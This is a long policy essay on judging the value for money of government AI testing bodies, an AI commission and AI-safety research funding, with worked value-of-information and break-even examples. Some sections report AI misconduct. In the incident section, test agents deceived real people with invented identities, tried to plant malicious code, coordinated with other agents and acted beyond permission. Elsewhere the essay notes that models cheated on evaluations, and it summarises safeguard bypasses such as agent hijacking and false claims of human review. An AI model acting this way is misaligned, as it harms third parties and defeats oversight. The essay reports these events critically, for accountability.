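To keep the scores comparable, AISI had also stopped each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In July 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* warned that limits like this understate what models can do. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million, one recent model's task length rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The higher limit also made the trend for models released over the previous year about 60 per cent steeper. If the same correction applied to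 the earlier estimate, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about 2.9. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) pointed out that tests with low token limits could distort decisions about whether to release a model.

A single proper test is not expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 per attempt with the higher limit, and a maximum below $60. One of AISI's analyses covered 78 cyber tasks, and at that average, ten attempts at each would cost about $7,800 per model. A ministry that saved most of that sum and underestimated a dangerous model would have achieved economy by sacrificing effectiveness.

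But the cost will rise. Each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. AISI also estimates that work that would take a person weeks needs billions of tokens. Based on its reported costs, a billion tokens would cost up to $1,200, so ten attempts at a task using that many each time would cost up to $12,000. AISI has since released a free tool that stops a test when further attempts would add little, which should help limit the cost.

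In October 2024 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, helped run a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where a few dozen researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST had finished a report on the exercise but never published it. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that officials feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

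The companies that took part presumably learned something, so the money was not all wasted. But the exercise also tested NIST's guidance on assessing AI risks, and the researchers had found some of its categories too vague to use. Other organisations following the same guidance could have benefited from knowing that.

### What others had already shown

Officials could have learned without AISI that AI was getting better at hacking. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it thought the model dangerous enough to start a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was measuring progress on software tasks with a method that AISI borrowed. AISI calculated from METR's results that the length of software tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.2 months,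 close to its own figure for cyber tasks.

Irregular, a private security company, had seen success on its hard cyber tasks rise from near zero to about 60 per cent. It also worked with AISI on the first study of token limits and found the same effect in its own tests. The discovery that tests with low token limits understate ability therefore came partly from the private sector.

In the argument over Mythos, sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, since a company can attract customers by calling its product too powerful to release. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, pointed out that AISI had used the same cyber tests since 2023 and could therefore compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms. Irregular could make similar comparisons, but AI developers pay for much of the work in its field, and OpenAI describes it as a testing partner. METR has no such product to sell, though it concentrated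 on software rather than attacks. The part of AISI's contribution least likely to have existed without public money is its neutral record of several years of cyber tests.

Government testing has been less useful for declaring a model safe. According to Raconteur, a business magazine, OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, do not use the same standard tests, and some critics say that such results can't support a judgment about a model as a whole. One response is for the two bodies to test models together. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

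### Flaws that companies fixed

The best evidence that government tests changed anything comes from developers. In July 2025 a CAISI team examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

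This is direct use, because CAISI gave OpenAI a specific finding and OpenAI fixed the problem at once. It is also probably additional, at least in part, because OpenAI had already launched the product when CAISI attacked it, and OpenAI's own checks had missed the problem. Another researcher might have reported it a month later, in which case CAISI's work spared customers a month of exposure.

AISI concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse. Between May and August 2025 it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In response, OpenAI changed the products, how it enforces its rules and how it trains its filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters that guard its Claude models. The government testers could get past an early version by falsely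 claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, a weakness Anthropic then patched. Another attack hid harmful exchanges in code, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of such attacks.

These accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs on the same day, 12 September 2025. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* welcomed both, and two weeks later NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) cited them as proof of CAISI's value. All four announcements therefore rely on the accounts of two companies, both of which gain from appearing open to scrutiny. Those accounts are still fairly good evidence, because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. But Anthropic credits the two governments' testers together, so AISI and CAISI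 could each claim the same repair.

The number of flaws also overstates the danger that the testers removed. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the private reasoning of the software that watches for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. An ordinary criminal would have had none of this, and OpenAI says some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without it. By the end of the work, AISI judged that a general attack on the complete system took sophisticated methods and would set off many warnings. That is some evidence of improvement, although AISI had helped to make the improvement it was judging. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical newsletter article by ailabwatch, observed that once OpenAI had fixed the flaws its testers found, nobody outside could tell how hard it was to find more.

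OpenAI had other testers too. It reports more than 5,000 hours of work in three campaigns on its biological safeguards. VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, of which 16 exceeded the company's risk thresholds. These groups would surely have made some of AISI's dozen findings themselves. Neither company says how many flaws only the government testers found, the figure a finance ministry would most want.

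Another American agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, has a better claim to have done what nobody else could. The agency, which looks after America's nuclear warheads, worked with Anthropic on a filter to recognise conversations about nuclear misuse. Anthropic now uses the filter on Claude. A private company would struggle to write a good one alone, since the people who know which details are dangerous are not allowed to discuss them. Anthropic's early data suggested that the filter works well on real conversations, but it has not been in use for long.

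### Decisions inside government

In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI's tests had found many flaws that companies fixed before release, and that AISI shared its insights with departments to help protect critical infrastructure. His answer appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions. In another answer on the site, to an MP who asked whether he would publish an AI security strategy, he said that the government had "improved AI model security, and built UK resilience against threats". He did not name a decision that had changed because of AISI.

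AISI says its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is not meant to make policy recommendations, so it is hard to trace decisions to the report. When it came out, the UK government said officials would use it to inform policy. A reviewer could now ask each department which policy it had in mind.

AISI's findings can most clearly lead to public action through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses. But the advice after AISI's first test of Mythos Preview was to install security updates, control access, keep good logs and join the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme, which dates from 2014. A firm that had followed the scheme for ten years would have had nothing to change. The NCSC has also published newer advice on using AI models to find weaknesses in software, though it might well have done so anyway once such models existed.

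Washington has made a more concrete decision. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review. CAISI's evidence ought to matter in such a review, but Ticong does not mention any role for it. CAISI's results changed who in the world could use one of the most powerful models if they persuaded officials to ask for the limit, but not if the officials relied on Anthropic's own warnings.

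Some of AISI's effects may be secret, since its results could feed into intelligence assessments or military planning that ministers can't discuss, though an auditor with clearance could check them. Among the effects Narayan cited is the Alignment Project, through which AISI and its partners are distributing up to £27 million to researchers. This shows how much the institute is spending, but not whether its findings have influenced any other part of the government.

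### Whether anyone is safer

There is no direct evidence that government testing has reduced harm, and it would be surprising to find any so soon. If criminals have not used ChatGPT Agent to impersonate its customers, that could be because of CAISI's repair or because criminals never noticed the flaw.

The apparent lack of major attacks since the release of powerful cyber models is ambiguous in the same way. Epoch AI reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. The safeguards that AISI had helped to strengthen may have kept attackers out. Or a model that can take over an undefended practice network may be less dangerous in a real one, in which case AISI's tests made the threat look more urgent than it was. Attacks may also have occurred that nobody has yet traced to a model.

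Developers could do more to distinguish between these explanations. When a government tester reports a flaw, the developer can search its old logs to see whether anyone had already used it. Finding a flaw that outsiders had often tried to exploit over several years would be worth much more than finding one they had never tried. Developers could give an auditor the totals without publishing the details. They could also record how often attackers try a method after the repair, to show what the repair is preventing.

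### When the test caused the trouble

Testing can cause harm too. On 25 July 2026 AISI began an exercise in which seven models attacked simulated networks in 122 runs. It had given them access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and the developers' cyber filters were off. Three days later its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs.

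In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source program. It invented several identities and used them to press the program's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same task, and some of those agents reused its accounts. Agents running on Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of their 43 runs. AISI found no lasting damage, but said that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

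AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alarm, though the activity had been going on for up to three days. It explained that some of the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, that the agents had no explicit rule against using the internet in this way, and that no system was monitoring the runs in real time. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

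AISI had reason to reconsider. On 21 July, four days before the exercise started, it had published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. In April it had shown that an agent inside one of its isolated test systems could work out which organisation was running it, despite precautions. AISI still ran the next test much as before, although it had commissioned and published this research that bore on its own safety. If specialists can be slow to act on their own findings, a ministry that receives those findings in a 40-page document will probably be slower.

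AISI called the incident "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That is partly fair, since AISI says it had never before seen an AI system try to deceive real people without being prompted, and it disclosed the incident in detail. But a general security alarm revealed the behaviour, not the test itself, and strangers on the internet bore the risk without agreeing to it.

Private testers had similar accidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Irregular had told one of OpenAI's models to attack a fictional target whose name happened to match a real website. Irregular had meant to cut the test off from the internet but misconfigured it, and the model broke into the real site. Anthropic reported four similar incidents in evaluations that an outside partner had built. Closing a government testing body would therefore not have prevented such accidents, although the government would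 not have been blamed for them.

AISI has promised to limit internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It also turned the accident into a test and reported results in September, which took two months and is fast for a public body. It found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

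AISI may also have lost some of its access because of the incident. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, and that this had caused concern in the British government. By then Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests, including those by other evaluators, but neither side has explained the decision. The Cabinet Office told the newspaper that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic.

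Whatever the reason, AISI lost the chance to find flaws that Anthropic could fix before launch, which is when its work has had the best-documented effect. Anthropic's own simulations suggest that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for its predecessor, according to Ticong. AISI could not check this before customers started using the model.

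### The commission that wanted $32 billion

AISI and CAISI produce findings, so a reviewer has to search for any decisions that followed. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was easier to check because it produced hundreds of pages of recommendations, and its admirers could count how many became policy.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and allowed it up to $10 million from the next year's defence budget. The commission worked until October 2021, so any money it received from later budgets would add to its total cost. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired its 15 members. In its final report in March 2021, the commission urged the government to double spending on non-defence AI research every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026.

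Congress provided roughly $3 billion in 2024, according to SCSP, which is less than a tenth of the commission's target. But the commission's schedule called for only $8 billion that year, so spending was three-eighths of the planned level. SCSP has an interest in the figure because Schmidt founded it after the commission closed and the commission's former executive director runs it.

Missing the $32 billion target may not have been a mistake. SCSP explains that the figure matched government spending on biomedical research, so it was not based on an estimate of what additional AI funding would achieve. The history of the biomedical budget is also a reason for caution. Congress doubled it between 1998 and 2003, then let it stagnate, and many young scientists attracted by the boom could not get grants. The commission wanted AI spending to grow faster, doubling in a single year and then three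 more times.

In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators endorsed the commission's $32 billion target. The commission had therefore influenced what they were prepared to say, which is a kind of conceptual use, but the endorsement did not lead to the funding.

The commission had more success with cheaper proposals, such as a shared computing service for academics who could not afford to train AI models. The defence law for fiscal 2021 set up a task force to plan the service, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot in 2024. Academics at Stanford University had already been campaigning for a similar service, so it is hard to tell how much the commission contributed.

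The commission also wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. All three countries had introduced such restrictions by the end of 2023. However, the US government was already pressing the Dutch government to block these exports before the commission reported, so it is unclear how much the commission contributed.

The share of recommendations that the government adopted depends so heavily on the counting method that no single percentage is very useful. The commission published interim recommendations, repeated some of them later and drafted legal text for others. A simple count would give a task force the same weight as the $32 billion. It would also favor a commission that asked for things that were cheap or that Congress was about to do anyway.

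Even a fair count of adopted recommendations would measure how persuasive the advice was, not how good it was. Three countries have adopted controls on chipmaking machines, but experts still disagree about whether the controls slow China's progress in AI or mainly encourage it to build its own machines. Several commissioners held senior positions at companies that sell AI and cloud computing, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. They knew the subject well, but their employers also stood to gain if the government bought more of these products. The Pentagon and Congress might have adopted their advice because of their expertise or because of their employers' interests.

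A reviewer can learn more by choosing a few important recommendations and writing down what the commission expected each to achieve. For the computing service, that might be the number of academics who trained a model they couldn't otherwise have trained. The reviewer would then compare the result with the cost of the service, since the commission's $10 million is far less than the government spends when it follows such advice.

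### No auditor's verdict

Neither Britain's National Audit Office nor its American equivalent, the Government Accountability Office, appears to have published a value-for-money study of AISI or CAISI. When an MP asked in February 2026 what assessment the government had made of its methods for modelling the risks of frontier AI, the government's reply, available on Parallel Parliament, described AISI's purpose but cited no assessment.

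Auditors would have more evidence than they had at the Office of Net Assessment, because both the public tester and the developer would have records of a repaired flaw. AISI and CAISI could keep a register of the flaws they report, with the date of each report, how serious they thought the flaw was, whether the developer already knew about it, and when it was repaired. The developer would confirm the entries. An auditor with access to both sets of records could then estimate how many flaws the public testers found first and how much sooner those flaws were repaired as a result.

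The number of reports in the register should not become a target, because a team whose budget depends on it can easily split one serious weakness into six small ones. AISI would also need to record tests that found nothing new, since reassurance is part of what a government is buying and a list of successes alone would repeat the problem with RAND's history. To assess the July incident, the auditor would need to know the staff time spent on the investigation, the cost of the METR review that AISI plans, and any later tests that companies refused to allow.

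## Estimating a study's value before paying for it

Tracing decisions, auditing contracts and counting repaired flaws all evaluate work that a government has already bought. A finance ministry deciding on next year's grants needs an estimate before the work exists. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much, on average, having a study beforehand would improve a decision. Break-even analysis, which gave an undemanding test for the Office of Net Assessment, leaves the reader to judge whether a benefit large enough to cover the cost is likely.

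### How a study can earn its price

A study has value for a decision only if some possible finding would change the choice. Even an accurate traffic report doesn't help a driver choose a route if she will take the coast road regardless.

In symbols, let P(s) be the probability of each possible situation s, and let c(a, s) be the cost of taking action a in that situation. Without a study, the ministry picks the one action with the lowest average cost:

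Cost without the study = min over a of [ Σ P(s) × c(a, s) ]

With a study, the ministry receives a finding x before it chooses. It revises its probabilities to P(s | x), the probability of s given that finding, and picks the best action for each finding. The average over all the findings it might receive is:

Cost with the study = Σ P(x) × min over a of [ Σ P(s | x) × c(a, s) ]

The value of a study's information is the expected cost of a ministry's decision without the study minus the expected cost with it. It can't be negative, because the ministry can still do what it would have done without the study. That holds only if the ministry knows how reliable the study is and no rival changes its behaviour in response.

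In an invented example, a ministry puts the chance of an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid in the next ten years at 10 per cent (p) and the loss from an attack at £30 billion (L). Protecting the grid now would cost £2 billion (C) and cut the loss by 80 per cent (r), to £6 billion.

No protection: p × L = 0.1 × £30 billion = £3 billion

Protection: C + p × (1 − r) × L = £2 billion + 0.1 × £6 billion = £2.6 billion

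Protecting is £0.4 billion cheaper on average. It is the better choice whenever p is greater than C ÷ (r × L), which here is 2 ÷ 24, or 8.3 per cent.

Now suppose the ministry can first commission a study of the rival's preparations. If the threat is real, the study has a 70 per cent chance (d) of detecting it. If there is no threat, the study has a 20 per cent chance (f) of raising a false alarm. The ministry will protect the grid only if the study produces a warning.

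| Situation | Chance | Cost if it happens | Share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat, warning | 7% | £8 billion | £0.56 billion |
| Real threat, no warning | 3% | £30 billion | £0.90 billion |
| No threat, false alarm | 18% | £2 billion | £0.36 billion |
| No threat, no warning | 72% | £0 | £0 |
| Total | 100% | | £1.82 billion |

The general formula for the total is C × [p × d + (1 − p) × f] + p × L × (1 − r × d). The study lowers the expected cost from £2.6 billion to £1.82 billion, so it is worth £0.78 billion to a ministry that acts on it. Acting on it is sensible because protection becomes worthwhile when the chance of a real threat exceeds 8.3 per cent. A warning raises that chance from 10 to 28 per cent, and no warning lowers it to 4 per cent.

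Three times out of four, the study gives no warning and the ministry keeps the £2 billion it would have spent on protecting the grid, which saves £1.5 billion on average. In exchange, the ministry accepts a 3 per cent chance that an attack will hit an unprotected grid, which adds £0.72 billion to the expected cost. Without the study, that chance was zero because the ministry would have protected the grid anyway. The study is therefore worth £0.78 billion, even though it makes the worst outcome more likely. A government that considers a long blackout worse than its cost in money should value the study at less than that, as would a minister who expects to take the blame.

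The study's value depends heavily on the starting probability. If the chance of the threat is only 1 per cent, the expected loss without protection is £0.3 billion, and the ministry would not spend £2 billion to reduce it. A warning from the study would raise the estimate to 3.4 per cent, below the 8.3 per cent at which protection becomes worthwhile. The ministry would therefore leave the grid alone whatever the finding, so the same study would be worth nothing.

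With these costs and this accuracy, the study can change the choice only if the ministry's initial probability is between about 2.5 and 19.5 per cent. The study is worth most, £0.92 billion, when that probability is 8.3 per cent and the ministry is indifferent between the two options. Officials can check whether a study could change a decision without exact figures by asking the people who will make it what they would do today and what finding would change their minds. If they can't name one, the study needs another justification, such as training analysts.

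Sometimes the best option is a better study. If the researchers could cut false alarms from 20 to 5 per cent, a warning would raise the 1 per cent chance to about 12 per cent, and the ministry would act on it. The study would then be worth about £55 million. In the original case, a study that was always right would be worth £1.8 billion, so no study of this question can justify a higher price.

### Officials who ignore it, or trust it too much

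All these figures assume that the ministry will act on the finding. If there is only a 5 per cent chance of that, the £0.78 billion falls to £39 million. That is still about 40 times the £971,000 full cost of the hypothetical submarine study. But the estimate now depends as much on the 5 per cent as on anything about the grid, and institutes applying for grants have an incentive to overestimate that chance.

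A ministry can check that figure by tracing whether a random sample of its past studies changed any decisions. If none of 30 did, the true rate is probably below 10 per cent. The ministry should also subtract the value of what it would have learned anyway. If its intelligence agencies would have supplied the same warning in half the cases, the £39 million falls by roughly half.

Delay also reduces the study's value. Suppose the study takes a year, during which the ministry waits, and the attack is equally likely to come in any of the ten years. The warning would then come too late in a tenth of the cases that the study would have caught. Those cases have a combined probability of 0.7 per cent, and each costs £24 billion more than it would have with protection, so the wait lowers the study's value by about £0.17 billion, from £0.78 billion to £0.61 billion.

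A study can also have a negative value if officials trust it more than they should, as Gouré's reading of the Viet Cong interviews may have had. Suppose the grid study is no better than chance and gives a warning 20 per cent of the time whether or not there is a threat. Officials who believed in its supposed accuracy would follow it, and their expected cost would be £2.92 billion, £0.32 billion more than if nobody had commissioned it. Before buying advice on a decision this large, a ministry should spend some money to find out how often the team's earlier forecasts were right.

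### Break-even analysis

Value-of-information analysis needs several numbers that nobody can supply for many studies. Break-even analysis needs fewer. If a project costs K and would bring a benefit of B if it succeeded, it pays for itself when its chance of success is at least K ÷ B. For example, a grid study that costs £971,000 and would bring £780 million if the ministry followed it breaks even when the chance of the ministry following it is about 1 in 800. British appraisers call this break-even figure a switching value, because the recommendation changes at that point.

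The method is more informative when the benefit is avoiding a kind of loss that has already happened. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide. AI did not cause that failure, but Jackson expects that accidents involving AI may become a persistent feature of business, so the outage is a reasonable model for a bad AI accident.

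IFP's enlarged CAISI would cost $84 million a year. If AI accidents costing American firms $5 billion each happened once a year, the centre would have to prevent 1.7 per cent of them to pay for itself. If such accidents were rarer, it would have to prevent a larger share.

| How often such an accident would happen | Share the centre would have to prevent |
|---|---|
| Every year | 1.7% |
| Every 5 years | 8.4% |
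| Every 10 years | 17% |
| Every 50 years | 84% |
| Every 100 years | 168%, which is impossible |

Unlike the claim that the Office of Net Assessment had to improve Pentagon spending by only 0.0024 per cent, this calculation can show that the spending is not worthwhile. It also gives people a specific figure to dispute. Preventing one accident in 60 seems well within reach of a centre whose testers found a serious flaw in ChatGPT Agent. Preventing one in six is much less plausible, because Jackson himself argues that managing AI risk depends less on how developers build models than on how others use them, and CAISI mainly tests models.

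The calculation leaves out benefits unrelated to accidents, such as informing military planners about foreign models. It also uses the total cost, including what the administration has already requested. If accidents happened once a decade, the additional $56 million a year would have to prevent a further 11 per cent of them to break even.

### RAND's $10 billion question

In March 2026 RAND applied break-even analysis to a much larger sum, an investment of $10 billion, in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. According to a short description reproduced on a public discussion website in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), the aim was to find out whether such an investment "could be justified across various plausible assumptions about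 AI risks, benefits, and costs".

"Could be justified" is a modest standard, because an investment can meet it under some assumptions and fail under others that are just as plausible. A finance ministry should therefore care most about where the answer changes from yes to no. RAND was valuing technical research meant to make AI systems more reliable and harder to attack, so a favourable answer would not show that studies of deterrence or treaties are worth funding. A policy study usually has to change an official's mind before it has any effect, whereas engineers can build a better safeguard into a product without asking a minister.

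The sum is large by the standards of government research. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from a Washington think tank, puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, so $10 billion is about three years' worth. US private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024.

Simple arithmetic (not RAND's) shows what $10 billion would have to achieve through preventing a single disaster.

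| Loss from the disaster | Fall in its probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $13 billion, like the CrowdStrike failure worldwide | 77 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |

If the worst accidents are about the size of the CrowdStrike failure, the research would have to prevent two that would each have cost American firms $5 billion. If one such accident happens every five years, that is half of those expected over the next two decades. Preventing that many would be difficult, since some firms will install software carelessly however good the research is. If a trillion-dollar accident is a real possibility, reducing its probability by one percentage point seems much easier, though nobody could confirm afterwards that the research had done so.

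RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, a page listing its research on the subject, describes an earlier break-even analysis, an October 2025 report on what must be true for the benefits of preventing or preparing for AI disasters to justify the costs. Jackson, one of its two authors, explains that they based their AI scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs from millions of dollars to billions or more. Even the largest fell well short of a national catastrophe, so the top half of the table is the better guide to these scenarios. Anyone defending the $10 billion would have to argue that the research would help avoid many smaller accidents or something worse than the scenarios.

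The other possible benefit is that people use trustworthy systems more. Matheny, testifying to Congress as head of RAND, warned that a major AI accident could cause America to lose its lead in the technology, much as accidents had set back acceptance of nuclear power. Suppose AI was adding 1 per cent to American output, or about $300 billion a year, and an accident would delay that gain by one year. Research costing $10 billion would then break even if it reduced the chance of the accident by a little over three percentage points. The 1 per cent is an invented figure, and at 0.1 per cent the research would have to reduce the chance by more than 30 points to break even.

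Developers would do some of the research without public money, because they lose customers when their products fail. CNAS (2025), in advice to the White House, argued that private capital leaves certain kinds of AI research underfunded and that federal money should go to those. This is probably right, but it supports funding only those kinds of research, not all research on trustworthiness. If companies would have done 40 per cent of the $10 billion programme themselves, the remaining 60 per cent would have to produce all the benefit, and the required reduction in the chance of a trillion-dollar accident would rise from one percentage point to 1.7.

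The study appears to be by RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which also simulates crises involving artificial general intelligence. The centre relies on operating income and philanthropic gifts, like the RAND centre behind the data-centre report.

### Invented probabilities

The result of the calculation depends on the chance of an attack on the grid, and nobody knows whether that is 10 per cent or 1 per cent. An official can therefore choose the higher figure to justify the study or the lower one to save the money, and the formulas will make that guess look like a measurement.

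A minister who refuses the study without using the formulas is still guessing that the threat is unlikely, or that nobody would act on the warning. Writing the guess down makes it easier to challenge. Two people who put the threat at 5 and 15 per cent disagree by a factor of three, but both should want the study because their estimates fall within the range from 2.5 to 19.5 per cent.

The objection is much stronger when experts disagree by more than that, as they do about catastrophe from AI. One answer is to choose projects whose value does not depend on the disputed probability. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an article by Fist, Khan and colleagues from IFP and elsewhere, recommends only measures that have low costs or clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely. Its seven areas for action include verification research, which is already useful for export controls.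 It also says that some measures will be impossible later unless governments prepare for them now.

This is a sensible rule for a first grant, but it tends to favour cheap projects over good ones, and 23 cheap projects can add up to an expensive programme. It also doesn't help funders assess a study that would be valuable only if the feared threat were real, such as one on how to respond to a rival's much more capable model. To value that study, someone has to estimate how likely the threat is and defend the estimate.

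### Losses that swamp everything else

If a disaster is bad enough, almost any spending on preventing it passes a break-even test. *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, a Platypus Economics newsletter article, introduces the subject with the example of car airbags. If an airbag costs $500 and saves one life for every 10,000 cars, saving a life costs $5 million, and a regulator can decide whether that is too much.

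The Stanford economist Charles Jones has estimated how much it is worth spending to reduce the existential risk from AI. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, a little more than the country produces per head in a year. If the risk is spread over 20 years, spending about 5 per cent of national income every year could be worthwhile. Jones's *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* uses a fuller model. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year was worthwhile, without counting any benefit to future generations.

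For the United States, 1 per cent is about $300 billion a year, more than 3,500 times the cost of IFP's enlarged CAISI. Accepting that figure would not justify funding every proposal with "AI risk" in its title, because Jones's result depends on how effective the spending is. His model can show that an effective programme would be worth a great deal, but not that a particular institute's programme is effective. Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he could not give the exact right amount to spend.

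A study's value is hard to estimate when it depends on a very small probability, because nobody can tell from a proposal whether the study has a one in a million or a one in a billion chance of preventing a loss. If the loss is £10 trillion, the first chance makes the study worth £10 million and the second makes it worth £10,000.

A ministry can avoid part of this problem by comparing projects aimed at the same disaster. If two studies would both reduce the risk of an AI-made epidemic, the size of the epidemic affects the value of both in the same proportion, so the comparison depends only on how much each reduces the risk. The epidemic's estimated size may still help the ministry set the total budget, but it doesn't help it choose between applicants.

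Value-of-information analysis works better than break-even analysis when losses are large. If the attack on the grid still has a 10 per cent chance but would cost more than about £62.5 billion, rather than £30 billion, the ministry should protect the grid even when the study produces no warning, so the study is worth nothing. Someone who argues that the danger is both likely and enormous is therefore arguing for building the protection at once, and would have to explain why the ministry should pay for research first. Research becomes valuable again if the danger is enormous but unlikely. With a loss of £300 billion and a 1 per cent chance, the grid study is worth about £0.87 billion.

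### Counting the same benefit twice

Suppose two teams study the grid independently, each with the accuracy already described. Either study alone would be worth £0.78 billion, but together they are worth only about £0.95 billion, because the second often repeats what the ministry already knows. The second study therefore adds about £0.17 billion, less than a quarter of what its team could truthfully claim it was worth alone. It would add even less if both teams relied on the same intelligence reports.

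Research on safer AI can also tempt analysts to count a benefit twice. Jackson recommends judging AI by its net benefit, what remains after the costs of accidents and misuse. Suppose AI brings a country $100 billion a year and accidents cost $20 billion, leaving $80 billion. If research halves the accidents, the net benefit rises to $90 billion, a gain of $10 billion. An analyst who reports both "$10 billion of accidents avoided" and "$10 billion more net benefit from AI" has counted the same money twice. Any benefit claimed from people using safer AI more needs the same care, because some of that extra use will cause accidents.

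A reviewer can prevent most double counting by first valuing the whole programme, as the difference between what the government would decide with all the studies and what it would decide with none. The authors can then divide that value among the studies in any way they like, as long as the shares add up to no more than the total.

### Findings that speed up a race

Better information never harms a lone decision-maker who knows how reliable it is, but it can harm two rivals watching each other. If a study concludes that the first country to build a highly capable AI will gain a lasting advantage, the government that paid for it may hurry. Its rival will notice, hurry too, and cut back on safety tests. Both may then be worse off than if nobody had done the study, even if its conclusion was correct.

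In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller described how belief in a winner-takes-all race could itself cause trouble. Frelinger spoke of "self-induced fears" that make countries less predictable. Such harm could matter even if it were improbable. If a study were worth £39 million and its publication raised the chance of a £100 billion conflict by 0.04 percentage points, the harm would cancel the benefit. These figures are invented, and the previous objections warn against such calculations. The same method would add to the study's value if it made the conflict slightly less likely.

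Whether a study speeds up or slows down an AI race depends a good deal on what it finds. Research suggesting that a lead in AI would be brief, or that an uncontrolled system would threaten two rival countries, gives both a reason to slow down. A game-theory report by RAND suggests that countries will have an incentive to accelerate until they can coordinate on the basis of "common knowledge of the global risks", meaning that each side knows about the danger, knows that the other side knows, and so on. A secret study can't create common knowledge, so the model gives governments some reason to publish work on shared dangers, although it leaves out much of the real rivalry.

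A ministry could keep findings about its own advantages secret and publish findings about dangers. But the same paper often contains both, and a rival may suspect that a published warning is a trick to slow it down. Warnings from joint research would be more convincing. The objection that this research could fuel a race justifies thinking about publication before signing a contract, but it is a weak reason not to do the research, because Washington and Beijing already behave as though they are competing and will go on commissioning secret studies.

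### When the assessor stands to gain

RAND does a lot of research on AI, so a large national programme might well bring it contracts. IFP's staff recommended both a bigger CAISI and more verification research. Platypus Economics discloses that Jones is on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, which sells AI and spends money on making it safer, though he wrote the papers before he moved. None of this shows that anyone distorted the figures, but people who study a danger for a living tend to think it deserves more study, and many of them believed so before they took the job.

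Matheny told Congress that RAND avoids conflicts of interest through staff training, project screening and compulsory disclosure, and that it publishes its sources of funding. Such rules work well when a researcher owns shares in a company under study, but they do less about an institute's interest in the growth of its field, which every author and most peer reviewers share.

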